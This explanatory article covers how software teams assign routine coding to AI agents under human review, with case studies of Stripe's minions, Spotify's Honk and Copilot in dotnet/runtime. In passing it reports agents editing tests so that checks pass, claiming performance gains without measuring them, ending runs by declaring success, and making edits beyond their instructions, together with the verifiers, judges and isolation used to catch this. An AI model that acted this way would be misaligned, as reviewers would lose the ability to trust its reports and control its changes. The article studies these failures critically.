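# Giving routine coding tasks to language models under senior review: how the work is divided, and how agents get stuck

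## What does it mean to give a model the routine coding and leave the checking to senior engineers?

A coding agent is a language model that reads a software project's files, edits them and runs commands in a loop until it or the software running it ends the attempt. Since about 2025, software teams have given these agents a growing part of their routine work, such as small bug fixes, cleanups, missing tests and library upgrades. Experienced engineers choose the tasks and check the results.

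Teams divided work between senior and junior programmers in much the same way long before agents, and the arrangement worked without anyone designing it. According to *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026), it worked because experienced engineers could read a change faster than their junior colleagues could write it, so checking kept up. Agents can now produce a thousand lines in less time than a person needs to read a paragraph, and people read no faster than they used to.

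### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when an ordinary program, the harness, acts on some of that text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other agents use the same basic loop.

The harness first assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of the tools the model may use, a note on which folders it may write to, and the user's request. The model returns either a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder or run the tests, or a final message. If it returns a tool call, the harness executes the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This loop repeats until the model returns a final message, when control returns to the user. Each attempt, from the first prompt until the loop stops, is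 called a run, and the recorded sequence of actions and results is called its trajectory.

The basic agent loop ends when the model stops asking for tools and writes something like "I fixed the bug". The loop doesn't check that message against the state of the code, so a team that wants this check has to add it.

The prompt also keeps growing, and every model has a context window, which limits the total number of tokens (word fragments) it can read and write in a single call. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls before it finishes. If each step adds *k* tokens, the prompt at step *n* holds about *kn* tokens, and the harness has sent roughly *kn*(*n*+1)/2 in total. With 2,000 tokens a step, the hundredth prompt is 200,000 tokens long and the running total is about 10 million. Caching avoids most of the repeated computation, because each new prompt begins with an exact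 copy of the old one, but all 200,000 tokens still have to fit in the context window.

The usual remedy is compaction. Once the prompt passes a set length, the harness replaces it with a shorter version and continues the run. In an early version of Codex, the user had to trigger this by hand, and the model wrote a summary that became the new starting point. Codex now compacts automatically, and the replacement includes an encrypted item that, according to Bolin, preserves the model's latent understanding of the conversation. Outsiders can't easily judge how much that item preserves. *Scroll* (2026), a blog article on Codex's compaction limits, describes how detail omitted from the summary disappears permanently from the agent's working context. The agent can still reread the edited files on disk, but its reason for abandoning a fix two hours earlier may have been only in the discarded text.

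### One bug report, from filing to merge

In an invented example, a customer of an invoicing software company complains that an invoice dated 31 January 2026, payable in one month, shows a due date of 3 March. A support worker files a ticket, an entry in the team's task tracker with a description, an owner and a status. The senior engineer for billing reads it and recognises the fault. The code adds one to the month and gets 31 February, so the date library carries the three extra days into March. She considers the ticket routine because the fault is in one place and the correct date is easy to state. She notes on the ticket that the due date should be 28 February and assigns it to a coding agent.

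The agent starts a branch, a separate line of edits that leaves the main version of the code alone. It finds the function and writes a small test that creates an invoice for 31 January and expects 28 February. The test fails, so the agent has reproduced the fault. Grebenyuk (2026), in *Bring Receipts*, an app developer's account of his own routine, requires the agent to do this on a build without the fix before going further, and to stop if it can't. The agent then changes four lines, reruns the test, gets a pass and opens a pull request, a proposed change that shows its edits to reviewers before it joins the main version.

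Opening the pull request sets off continuous integration (CI), the automatic builds and tests that run on every proposed change. One of the tests for the reminder emails fails. It expects the date 3 March, because whoever wrote it years ago copied the date the program produced at the time. The agent reads the log, changes the expected date to 28 February and submits the change again, and everything passes.

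The senior engineer reviews the four changed lines in a minute. The edited test takes longer, because an agent that changes a test to match its own code may have either corrected an old mistake or disabled a valid check, and CI passes in both cases. *The executive's guide* (Bauer, 2025), which collected engineering teams' views for GitHub, the code-hosting platform, reports that they regard tests as necessary but not sufficient, and this case illustrates why. She looks up the payment terms, confirms that 3 March was never right, and asks for one more test covering a leap year. The agent adds it. She approves the pull request and merges it into the main branch, from which the company builds its next release.

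If the new date had caused trouble a week later, she or a colleague could have reverted the change by merging a second change that undoes the first. A revert restores the code, but it doesn't recall the invoices that went out in the meantime.

### Who watches, and who answers for the result

The engineer in the example could have worked in either of two ways. The first is attended use, in which a person follows the agent's steps, interrupts it and answers its questions. As late as March 2026, Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, asked the user by default to approve every file write and shell command, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*, and some developers switched the checks off. Anthropic announced in an October update to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that an automated check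 would take over these approvals by default in most of its apps on several plans. A person can therefore attend an agent today without approving each action.

An unattended agent works from request to pull request with nobody watching or answering questions. Having nobody to ask matters most when the request is vague. Suppose the engineer had left out her line about 28 February. An agent might reasonably choose 28 February, 1 March, or, if it took "one month" to mean thirty days, 2 March. Bolin points out that an agent can end its loop with a question for the user. A user at the keyboard can answer it, but an unattended agent must either stop and wait or pick a date itself, in which case the reviewer has to find that choice in the code.

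Practitioners mostly agree that a person remains responsible for code an agent writes. Bakker (2026), in *How (not) to use AI for pull requests and code reviews*, assigns responsibility to the developer who creates the pull request, whether or not an agent wrote the code. He says that developer needn't know every line but must understand what the change does and what it puts at risk. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, written with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, states the rule in a heading, "You land it, you own it", where landing a change means merging it. Vendors divide responsibility in a similar way. Marcelo Oliveira of GitHub, interviewed in Help Net Security's *GitHub Agentic Autofix and the question of who owns a bad AI* (2026), accepted accountability for the quality of the fixes GitHub's tool suggests but left the decision to merge with the customer.

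Bakker's rule fits attended use best. When an unattended agent opens the pull request, the person who assigned the ticket and the person who approved the merge could each be considered the owner. The team has to decide which one is, and many teams probably haven't. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which only 14% said their organisations had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review, so it had an interest in finding that such standards were lacking.

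In the same survey, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote, so checking is moving towards machines too. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, which introduced the company's review tool, described approval as "still a human call". By November 2026 the company was testing an agent that approves routine changes by itself wherever a team's written policy permits, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026). A senior engineer who writes such a policy still decides which changes are accepted, but does so for whole classes of change at once and before seeing any of them.

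### How much code this covers

The two best-known figures are self-reported by companies that sell coding agents. Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said in *Cloud Next '26* in April 2026 that 75% of new code at Google was "AI-generated and approved by engineers", up from 50% the previous autumn. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code appeared in February 2025.

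Pichai gave no counting method, and Google's own history shows how much the method can matter. Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024), in *AI in software engineering at Google*, defined the share for the autocomplete tools of that time as

share = accepted AI characters / (accepted AI characters + typed characters)

and left pasted text out of the sum. On that definition Google had already reached 50% in June 2024. That October Pichai told investors that AI generated "more than a quarter" of new code, a remark that The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse #113* recorded. The real share can hardly have halved over one summer, so the two numbers almost certainly count different things, and the 75% may rest on either method or on a third.

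Anthropic discloses more about its figure, which is the share of lines merged to production that it can attribute to Claude. The company considers this figure conservative because its attribution misses some of Claude's lines, and because the lines it doesn't attribute to Claude include files generated by other programs rather than people. Its leaders have also quoted 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

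Neither company is typical. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Microsoft had put its share of AI-written code at about 30% in April 2025, and that Salesforce had given a similar number. A study in *Science* estimated that AI wrote about 29% of Python functions by US programmers on GitHub. These figures are probably too low by now.

Even a carefully counted share of lines is a poor guide to how much work has moved from engineers to agents. If an agent renames a function across a codebase, changing 1,000 lines, while an engineer spends the same day on a three-line fix for a fault that was losing customers' payments, the agent has written 99.7% of the lines and made half of the changes. Most people would consider the engineer's change more valuable. The share also doesn't show who chose the task, whether the agent worked unattended, how often someone had to correct it, or how long the review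 took. Anthropic acknowledges a similar problem with measuring volume. Its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

In October 2026, Pichai called the number "meaningless", saying that AI now influences every piece of code Google touches, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. He pointed instead to submissions, which rose 30% in the four weeks after the company launched its Gemini 4 Argon model, and to rollbacks (Google's word for reverts), which fell by about a third. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* cautions that four weeks of before-and-after figures can't show how much of this the AI caused. Rollbacks are a closer measure of quality than a line count,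 though they only reflect faults that somebody found.

### Four ways it can fail

An agent may keep acting and spending without getting closer to a fix. Sometimes this is a live-lock, where the agent keeps responding to new events and so never looks idle. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reported that one pull request on Anthropic's Claude Code team went through more than fifty rounds of review in a night.

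An agent can also stop with a wrong result that looks finished. If the agent in the invoicing example had written a special case for 31 January, it would have passed its own test and reported success, but still got 31 March wrong. An attentive reviewer might well spot that mistake.

Some bugs pass both the existing checks and an automated reviewer. Anthropic re-examined the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, all of which had passed the checks in place at the time, and found that an automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of them before release.

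Finally, agents can produce more code than reviewers can read. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard found that developers using AI wrote about 30% more code, but the average review went from 7 days to 10.5, and there was no statistically significant rise in the amount of software completed. TechRadar summarises their paper in *AI agents are great at writing new code*.

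## How does a request become a merged change when no one watches the agent work?

The payments company Stripe runs unattended coding agents called minions. An engineer describes a task in a chat message, and nobody has to look at the work until there is a branch to check. *Minions*, a pair of posts by Stripe engineer Alistair Gray from February 2026, gives enough detail to follow a run from start to finish. Stripe's codebase is hard for an agent to work in because it has hundreds of millions of lines, mostly in Ruby, relies on in-house libraries unfamiliar to language models, and handles more than $1 trillion in payments a year.

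### From a chat message to a working machine

Most runs begin in Slack, a workplace chat program. An engineer tags the minion app in the thread where colleagues are discussing a change, and the minion gets the whole thread, including any links. Stripe engineer Steve Kaliski showed a shorter route in an interview for *How Stripe's AI 'Minions' Ship 1,300 PRs Weekly from a Slack Emoji* (Vo, 2026). He adds an emoji to a message, and his choice of emoji determines which repository the minion works in. His standing instruction is "Implement this task completely", followed by the text of the message. Some runs start from a ticket instead, such as the one Stripe's systems file when CI finds a flaky test, one that sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. The ticket includes a button that sets a minion to work on it.

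Such a short instruction leaves out a lot, and the software around the model supplies much of what is missing. Before the run starts, ordinary code fetches the contents of any links that look relevant, so the model has a linked ticket or design document from the start, even if it would not have opened it.

The minion works on a devbox, the same kind of rented cloud computer that Stripe's engineers use for their own coding. A devbox is ready within about 10 seconds because Stripe prepares a pool of them in advance, with the code copied and the slow first-time setup done. Each devbox is separate, so an engineer can start several minions at once without their edits colliding.

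The agent also needs to know how Stripe does things. Like many companies, Stripe keeps this information in rule files, which are notes for coding agents stored alongside the code. If every rule applied everywhere, the rules alone would fill the context window before the agent started work. Stripe therefore ties almost all of them to particular folders or file types, and the harness adds a rule when the agent reaches the code it covers. Stripe limits tools in a similar way. A central server called Toolshed offers nearly 500, for tasks such as searching the code or reading tickets and build results, but a minion gets only a small selection unless an engineer adds more.

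### Blueprints

Stripe built its minions' harness on the agent loop from goose, an open-source agent. In this kind of loop, described earlier, the model picks every next step. Stripe placed the loop inside a larger program that it calls a blueprint.

A blueprint is code that sets out the stages of a run. Some stages, such as "Implement task" and "Fix CI failures", are agent loops in which the model decides what to read, edit and run. Others are ordinary code that never calls a model. For example, "Run configured linters" checks the code for style errors and common mistakes without running it, and "Push changes" uploads the branch.

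Fixed code suits any step that the team can specify in advance and wants every time. An agent prompted to run the linters before it finishes will probably do so on most runs, but a blueprint runs them every time and uses no tokens on the decision. An agent loop is worth using where the right action depends on what the agent finds during the run, such as which file contains the fault or why a test has started to fail.

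Fixed code takes a lot of work to maintain when the cases it handles vary too much. Before it had agents, the music-streaming company Spotify used scripts to change code across its thousands of components. According to Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025), a script for the seemingly simple job of updating the outside libraries its Java programs use grew to more than 20,000 lines as engineers dealt with one corner case after another.

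Splitting the run into stages also lets each agent loop have its own tools and instructions, and lets the harness trim the conversation to what that stage needs. Stripe says that confining the model in this way makes the system more reliable. That is plausible, but the company gives no measurements comparing runs with and without blueprints.

### The two-round rule

Stripe tries to catch easily detected mistakes before they reach CI. The blueprint repeats the linting stage on the devbox until the branch is clean, and each push triggers further checks that take less than five seconds. Stripe wrote in a separate post that its Ruby tests would take four months to run one after another. CI therefore spreads them over many machines and runs only the relevant ones, which Stripe says are around 5% of the tests on average.

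After that, a minion gets at most two rounds of CI:

1. The blueprint pushes the branch, and CI runs.
2. Some failing tests have a known autofix, a repair that software can make without a model. The system applies these automatically.
3. If any failures have no autofix, the blueprint sends them back to an agent loop, which has one chance to fix them on the devbox.
4. The blueprint pushes again, and CI runs a second time. The branch then goes back to its human operator.

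In the invoicing example, the reminder-email test that expected 3 March would have used up the single retry. If the second CI run had failed on another test, the engineer would have received the branch with that failure still in it.

The rule limits only the number of CI runs. During the repair stage, the agent may edit the code and rerun a failing test many times before the second push. The limit also applies only to what the system does on its own, so once the branch returns, an engineer who thinks another attempt is worthwhile can send the minion back with new instructions.

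Stripe stops after two CI rounds because, it says, CI uses tokens, computing and time, and a model gains less from each further round. It publishes no data on this, and the gains per CI run may not shrink. Suppose 100 branches fail their first CI run and the agent repairs half of the remaining ones in every round. The second round then takes 100 CI runs to repair 50 branches, and the third takes 50 runs to repair 25. Both rounds take two CI runs per repaired branch, so there would be no reason to stop after the second.

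The returns diminish only if the branches that still fail after a repair attempt are the harder ones to fix. Suppose instead that 60 of the 100 have an easy fault, which the agent fixes 90% of the time, and 40 have a hard one, which it fixes 5% of the time. The second round fixes 56 branches, using fewer than two CI runs per fix. That leaves 44 branches for the third round, 38 of them hard. It fixes about seven, using about six CI runs per fix. These numbers are invented, but most programmers would recognise the pattern, and it's probably what Stripe has in mind.

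Port's *Inside Stripe's software factory*, a software vendor's compilation of public material, suggests that pressure on CI mattered more than any judgement about the agents' work. Stripe runs about 50,000 CI builds a week. If all of the roughly 1,300 minion pull requests merged each week used both CI rounds, they would account for 2,600 builds, about 5% of the total. This load is modest, though the estimate leaves out runs that never led to a merge. Unlimited retries could have made the load much larger.

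### Isolation instead of permission prompts

An attended agent asks for permission before it runs a command because it usually works on someone's own computer, with that person's passwords and access rights. Stripe turned these prompts off for its minions and relies on the devbox to limit the damage from mistakes. Devboxes sit in a test environment with no real customer data, no connection to the live payment services and no open access to the internet. If a minion wiped its devbox, Stripe would lose one run and a machine it can replace in seconds.

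This protection covers what a minion does on the machine, but the minion can affect things outside the machine in two ways. Its Toolshed tools connect to other internal systems, so Stripe has separate controls to stop minions from using the tools destructively. Its branch also leaves the devbox, and isolation doesn't make the branch's code correct. Once someone merges that code, it runs with real customers and money.

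Spotify isolates its agent even more tightly. The agent works in a container, a sealed-off environment on a shared machine, where it can read the relevant code, edit files and run checks, but do very little else. Other software pushes the code and interacts with users on Slack. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025) gives predictability as the main reason for this and the added security as a useful side effect.

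### Human review, and what the merge count leaves out

When a minion finishes, the engineer who started it looks at the branch. If the code is good, the engineer opens a pull request and asks a colleague to review it. Otherwise, the engineer can send the minion back or finish the work by hand. Stripe says that a run that isn't entirely right is often still an excellent starting point.

Minions never merge their own work, and Vo reports that their pull requests go through the same review as anyone else's. She argues that reviewers can trust a plausible-looking change in such a large codebase only because Stripe also has extensive tests and can return to the previous version after a bad release.

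A second reader can be useful even when the first is a capable engineer. In StaffEng's *I Haven't Opened an IDE Since November*, Will Maier, who manages Stripe's growth engineering team, recalled that one of his engineers had built an entire pull request on a made-up fact about another team's system. He was talking about AI tools at Stripe in general, so the change may not have come from one of Stripe's minions, but a minion's operator could make the same mistake.

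The first of Stripe's two posts reported over 1,000 merged pull requests a week, and the second, ten days later by Port's dating, reported over 1,300. Humans reviewed all of these and wrote none of the code. The number may have grown a good deal since. The organisers' event listing for Gray's *Stripe Minions* (2026), a talk recorded in May, refers loosely to "thousands of agent-written PRs a week" without giving a count.

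Stripe doesn't say how many runs produced those 1,300 merges. The minions would be far more dependable if it took 1,500 runs a week than if it took 5,000. Stripe's posts also don't report the share of runs that still fail after the second CI round, how long people spend reviewing each change, or how many merged changes are later reverted. The merge count also leaves out some useful work. If an engineer corrects three lines of a minion's branch by hand and merges it, the pull request isn't counted because it contains human-written code.

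The posts also don't break the total down by type of task. InfoQ's *Stripe Engineers Deploy Minions, Autonomous Agents Producing Thousands of Pull Requests Weekly* reports that minions do best on well-defined jobs such as configuration changes, library upgrades and small refactorings, which rearrange code without changing what it does. InfoQ attributes this claim to Stripe's engineers, but it doesn't appear in either of the company's posts.

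### Spotify's verifiers and its judge

Spotify built its agent, known internally as Honk, mainly for migrations, which require the same kind of change in hundreds or thousands of repositories. The company already had a system called Fleet Management that picked the repositories, ran a script on each and opened the pull requests. It replaced the script with an agent and a written prompt and left the rest of the system unchanged. Engineers can now also give Honk one-off tasks from Slack.

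By November 2025, teams at Spotify had merged more than 1,500 pull requests from its coding agent. InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026), a report on a talk by two Spotify engineers, says that by the following March the agent was reaching 1,000 merges every ten days. Half a year earlier, 1,000 merges had taken it three months. The March rate is about 700 merges a week, roughly half of Stripe's figure from February. Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* mentions 2.5 million automated pull requests, most of which nobody reviewed, but that total covers several years of Fleet Management, including old scripts, so it isn't a count of the agent's output.

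Spotify ranks the ways a run can go wrong. It considers a run that produces no pull request a minor annoyance, since someone can make the change by hand. A pull request that fails CI is worse, because an engineer has to decide whether the half-broken code is worth fixing. A change that passes CI but is still wrong is the worst, because reviewers can easily miss one among thousands of changes.

To prevent the last two, Spotify gives the agent verifiers, which are small programs that format, build and test the code. Each verifier starts automatically, depending on the type of project. For example, the Maven verifier runs if the main folder contains a file called pom.xml, which indicates that the project uses the Java build tool Maven. The agent doesn't see these details. It has a single tool for checking its work, which returns either a very short success message or only the relevant error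 lines, to save space in the context window.

The agent can call this tool at any point during a run. The harness also runs all the relevant verifiers when the model tries to finish, so the model can't end the run successfully just by saying the work is done. If a verifier fails at that point, the system doesn't open a pull request and shows the user an error message.

In the same situation, Stripe instead gives the unfinished branch to the engineer who asked for the change. The difference probably comes from who would receive the work. Stripe's engineer knows what the change is for, while a Spotify migration sends pull requests to many teams that didn't ask for them and have less reason to repair an agent's half-finished work.

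An agent's edits could pass the verifiers and still go beyond the prompt, for example by restructuring code or disabling flaky tests. Spotify therefore added a judge, a second call to a language model to check whether the proposed edits stayed within the original prompt. Over thousands of sessions, the judge vetoed about a quarter, and the agent corrected itself in about half of those cases.

Spotify said at the time that it hadn't yet evaluated the judge, so it's unknown how many of the vetoes in that quarter of sessions were right. The company had removed the judge by the time of the QCon talk. InfoQ reports that it had proved too rigid and blocked valid changes, and that as models improved, verification steps written into the prompt were sufficient. Some of the agents' "corrections" may therefore have removed something harmless. InfoQ's report of the talk gives no figures for how often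 agents exceed their instructions now that the judge is gone.

The automatic checks were expanded even as the judge was removed. The early verifiers ran only on Linux machines with one type of processor, so they couldn't handle iPhone apps, for example, which must be built on a Mac. Honk now pushes its branch to a separate service that starts the right builds in CI, waits for the results and opens a pull request only if everything passes.

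All of this depends on the repository having checks that the agent can run. Part 4 of Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* describes a migration away from two datasets that about 1,800 data pipelines read directly. Most of the repositories that the team chose for Honk had no unit tests that ran during the build, so the agent had no way to check its own work. Its first attempts also went wrong because its instructions were incomplete. The team had asked a model to write them from a migration guide for human engineers, and where they left gaps, Honk guessed, often incorrectly, which new field replaced which old one.

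The team rewrote the instructions with tables that listed every replacement. Where the choice depended on how a particular pipeline used the data, they told the agent to leave the field unchanged and add a comment with a link to the guide. An unattended agent can't stop to ask which replacement is right, so it leaves that decision to whoever reviews the pull request. Spotify rolled out 240 pull requests this way and estimates that the project saved ten weeks of engineering work. The teams that owned the pipelines had to test each change by hand before merging it.

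## Which tasks succeed, and how much help do they need?

Stripe and Spotify publish how many agent changes they merge, but not how many attempts failed. Open-source projects are more useful because their failed pull requests stay public. The fullest account is *Ten Months with Copilot Coding Agent in dotnet/runtime* (2026), by Stephen Toub of Microsoft. He counted every pull request that GitHub's Copilot coding agent opened in dotnet/runtime, the core repository of .NET, Microsoft's platform for building and running software.

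The agent, Copilot for short, works largely unattended on a cloud machine, much like Stripe's minions, and opens a pull request only when a repository maintainer asks for one. The codebase has about 14 million lines and decades of history, and it has to work on Windows, Linux, macOS and phones. Toub isn't neutral, since Microsoft owns GitHub and he is one of the two heaviest users of the agent in this repository. But his raw data are public, and he reports many failures.

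Between 19 May 2025 and 22 March 2026, Copilot opened 878 pull requests. By the end of that period, 535 had merged, 253 had closed without merging and 90 were still open. Excluding open pull requests, Copilot's merge rate was 67.9% (535 of 788), compared with 87.1% for Microsoft's own staff and 79.7% for outside contributors.

The 19-point gap in merge rate between Copilot and the staff is a poor measure of relative skill. Engineers gave the agent smaller, better-defined tasks and kept the difficult ones, which should have raised its merge rate. But they also used it to try ideas they weren't sure about. An engineer who tests such an idea on her own computer and drops it never opens a pull request, but if the agent runs the same test, its abandoned pull request counts as a failure.

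Maintainers later reverted 3 of the 535 merged agent changes (0.6%) and 33 of the 4,251 other merged changes (0.8%), which included work by Microsoft staff, outside contributors and automated bots. At the higher rate, the agent would have had four reverts instead of three, so the difference is not evidence that its changes were safer. Revert counts also leave out incomplete fixes that stay merged. In pull request #123223, Copilot correctly fixed the one case of a text-decoding bug that an engineer had reported. The engineer then found more variations, reopened the issue and wrote a second pull request himself, but the first still counts as merged and never reverted.

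### Merge rates by type of task

| Task type | Agent pull requests | Merge rate |
|---|---|---|
| Removal and cleanup | 77 | 84.7% |
| Testing | 99 | 75.6% |
| Refactoring | 86 | 69.7% |
| Bug fixes | 317 | 69.4% |
| Documentation | 52 | 68.1% |
| Updates and upgrades | 44 | 67.4% |
| New features | 131 | 64.5% |
| Performance | 46 | 54.5% |

Another 26 pull requests fit none of these categories, and few of them merged. Most of the differences in the middle of the table are small enough to be chance. With only 46 performance changes, chance could move their rate by about 15 points in either direction, and it could move the cleanup rate by about 8. The 30-point gap between those two rates is probably too large to be chance, but the 5-point gap between bug fixes and new features could easily be.

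Studies of other repositories have found something similar. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports acceptance rates of 84.0% for chores and 55.4% for performance work, almost the same as Toub's highest and lowest rates. In *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), maintenance tasks such as documentation and build configuration also did better than features and bug fixes. But *On the Adoption of AI Coding Agents in Open-source Android and iOS* (2026) found that the type of task made a clear difference in Android projects and hardly any in iOS ones.

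These acceptance rates depend on both the quality of the agent's work and how strict the reviewers were. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* acknowledges that documentation may be accepted more easily because reviewers demand less of it. The rates also depend heavily on which pull requests a study includes. Copilot's acceptance rate is 68.0% in *Comparing AI Coding Agents* and 45% in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects*.

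The cleanup in #122953 shows what the agent does well. The .NET code contained many version checks that were no longer needed because the oldest supported version passed all of them. Toub described the goal and the rules for different kinds of file, and Copilot edited 112 files, deleting 2,404 lines and adding 316. But it searched only part of the repository at first, and Toub had to tell it to search the rest.

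In that example a person had already decided which code was obsolete. In *RepoClean*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) left that decision to the agent. They took code that developers had deleted from 34 Python projects, put it back into newer versions so that some tests failed, and asked agents to find and remove it. The best of seven models, GPT-6 Astra, solved 23% of the 200 tasks. This is a harsher measure than a merge rate because every test file had to pass, no reviewer pointed out missed ones, and the average task involved about 257 lines in 16 files.

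On a subset of 40 tasks, Yuan and colleagues also told the agents which files contained the old code. This raised GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate from 15.0% to 27.5%, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's went from 20.0% to 17.5%, a difference of one task. Knowing where to look can evidently help, but the agent still has to work out which parts of a file the current program needs.

Performance work is at the other end of the table. Toub found that Copilot could write complicated low-level optimisations when an engineer specified them exactly. But it was poor at judging whether a change had made anything faster, and it would claim a doubling in speed without measuring it. The team requires measurements for every performance change, whoever wrote it, so it gave Copilot written instructions for using an existing benchmarking bot. When the bot returned disappointing results in pull request #124320, Copilot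 worked out that its approach was flawed and tried a better one, but the pull request still closed unmerged.

Other projects may be less careful. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) re-ran agents' rejected performance fixes and found that most of the claimed improvements failed. Since May 2025, maintainers have accepted between 53% and 69% of agents' performance fixes each month. The owner of one audio library opened a fix written by Codex and merged it 4 minutes later, with no review or comment. A merge is therefore weak evidence that the program got faster, and the 54.5% rate under the .NET team's rule may reflect better work than a higher rate elsewhere.

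### Two pull requests from one Saturday

In October 2025, Toub spent an hour at a birthday party with one of his children assigning more than 20 issues to Copilot from his phone. He skimmed each issue before assigning it to judge whether the problem was clear and the fix feasible. By evening he had reviewed 22 pull requests, two of which had very different results from each other.

The first, #120622, fixed a bug in one of .NET's engines for regular expressions, the patterns that programs use to search text. The engine mishandled certain empty matches when the text contained line breaks. Toub didn't know this code well and thought finding the fault himself would have taken hours, perhaps a day. Copilot found it and submitted a one-line fix with tests, which he reviewed in five minutes.

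Pull request #120633 was meant to make an internal function that computes SHA-1 hashes (digital fingerprints) use BCrypt, the cryptography library built into Windows. Copilot's first version was a tangle of platform checks, and it moved the code for each platform into its own file only after several rounds of feedback. The agent's machine ran Linux, so it couldn't test the Windows code it wrote. The change also made some compiled programs larger, which someone had to investigate. After more than 20 commits (saved sets of edits), the pull request was closed unmerged.

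Toub concluded that the agent was excellent at making well-specified changes, very good at investigating problems and relatively poor at designing solutions. The regex bug was probably much harder to locate than anything in the BCrypt task, but it had one right answer, which a test on the agent's machine could confirm. Many versions of the BCrypt change would have computed the correct hash but differed in program size and in how well they fitted the surrounding code. A test of the hash would not have measured either of those differences.

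This would also explain why the size of a change only weakly predicts whether it is merged. The merge rate was 80.0% for changes of up to 10 lines, fell to 64.0% for those of 101 to 500 lines, and rose to 71.9% for those above 1,000. Toub thinks the largest changes did better because many were mechanical, such as regenerating code from updated data.

The age of the codebase doesn't predict the merge rate well either. Toub contrasts dotnet/runtime with a software development kit for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. That project began in 2025, and he attributes its 77.3% merge rate partly to its lack of history. But Aspire, which began in 2023, had the lowest rate of the seven repositories he compares, at 64.8%, while the decades-old C# compiler project reached 74.7%. He describes Aspire's team as an early and aggressive adopter, so the team may have tried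 the agent on more doubtful tasks.

Teams also learn which tasks not to assign. Toub says the merge rates for the runtime's C++ code are misleadingly high because engineers assigned the agent few tasks there and chose them carefully. The agent made more mistakes in C++ than in C#, and its Linux machine couldn't compile or test the Windows parts.

### An agent that couldn't build the code

The .NET team began using Copilot without any preparation on the day GitHub announced it in May 2025. The repository had no instruction file, although building .NET requires particular commands in a particular order. The agent also worked behind a firewall that blocked most outside sites by default, because a request to an outside site could leak private code or passwords (Microsoft, 2025). The firewall also prevented Copilot from downloading the packages that .NET needs to build.

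The agent was therefore proposing fixes it could not compile or test. LeadDev described one early attempt that the team closed unmerged after Copilot could not access the dependencies it needed. Another attempt, #115762, drew more than a hundred comments, many of them hostile and from people outside the project, before the maintainers locked the discussion.

The team then opened the firewall to the package sources and wrote copilot-instructions.md, which explained how to build the code and what to expect. The build could take over 20 minutes, and Copilot kept running out of time when it tried to build the repository during a task, so the team also added a full build to the agent's setup. The team dropped this step in January 2026, once the agent no longer needed it.

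Pull requests from before the first of these changes had a merge rate of 38.1%. For those that came after, it was 69%.

### Did preparation matter more than the model?

Toub's main conclusion is that "preparation matters more than the model". The 38.1% figure corresponds to about 8 merges out of 21, a sample so small that the underlying rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 21% to 59%. Even the top of that range is below 69%, so the agent's results very probably improved, but it is harder to determine what caused the improvement.

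The timing supports him, because the merge rate rose within weeks of the setup changes, long before most of the later model upgrades. According to his monthly figures, 25 of the 36 pull requests opened in June and July (69%) merged.

His account explains the following months less well. From August to October, the merge rate fell to 60%, although the team was still improving its instructions. From November to March, it was about 71%. By then users could choose among newer models, and Toub says the work was noticeably better. Engineers had also learned to avoid open-ended problems, which would raise the rate, but better models encouraged them to try a broader range of tasks, which could lower it. A monthly average can't separate these effects.

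"Preparation" also covers two things that arrived at almost the same time, a working build and written instructions. Researchers have tested instructions separately, with unimpressive results. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave four agents 138 tasks from Python projects whose developers had written instruction files. The agents' success rate was 2.4 points higher with the files than without, a difference that chance could easily produce, and the files increased costs by up to 19%. The agents did follow the instructions. For example, they used the package tool uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't.

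In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) also found no measurable benefit. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs without a context file and 55.6% with one, while Codex went from 58.8% to 56.9%. The experiment had only 15 tasks for one agent and 17 for the other, and Khatri calculated that it would often have missed even a 30-point effect.

One of his projects, like .NET, has a test suite that takes more than 20 minutes. The project's file warned agents about this, and Claude Code then ran the full suite less often and finished about 24% sooner on average. This result comes from only five tasks, but it suggests that such a file can save time without making the code more correct.

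In both experiments the agents could run the project's tests from the start, which Copilot could not do in May 2025. But access to a working build may not have produced most of the early improvement in .NET. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code and Codex 200 bugs to fix, once with the agents free to run the code and once with instructions not to run it and the project's dependencies missing. The share of bugs fixed was on average only 1.25 percentage points lower without running the code, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

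That result probably doesn't fully apply to .NET. The bugs came from popular Python projects, which the models may have seen during training, and the agents often fixed them in a single edit. Python also has no separate compilation step, whereas a small mistake in C# can stop a whole project from building. When Copilot's change failed in CI, a maintainer had to decide whether passing the errors back was worth the effort. Still, Lin and colleagues' result makes it harder to assume that a missing build accounts for the entire 31-point rise.

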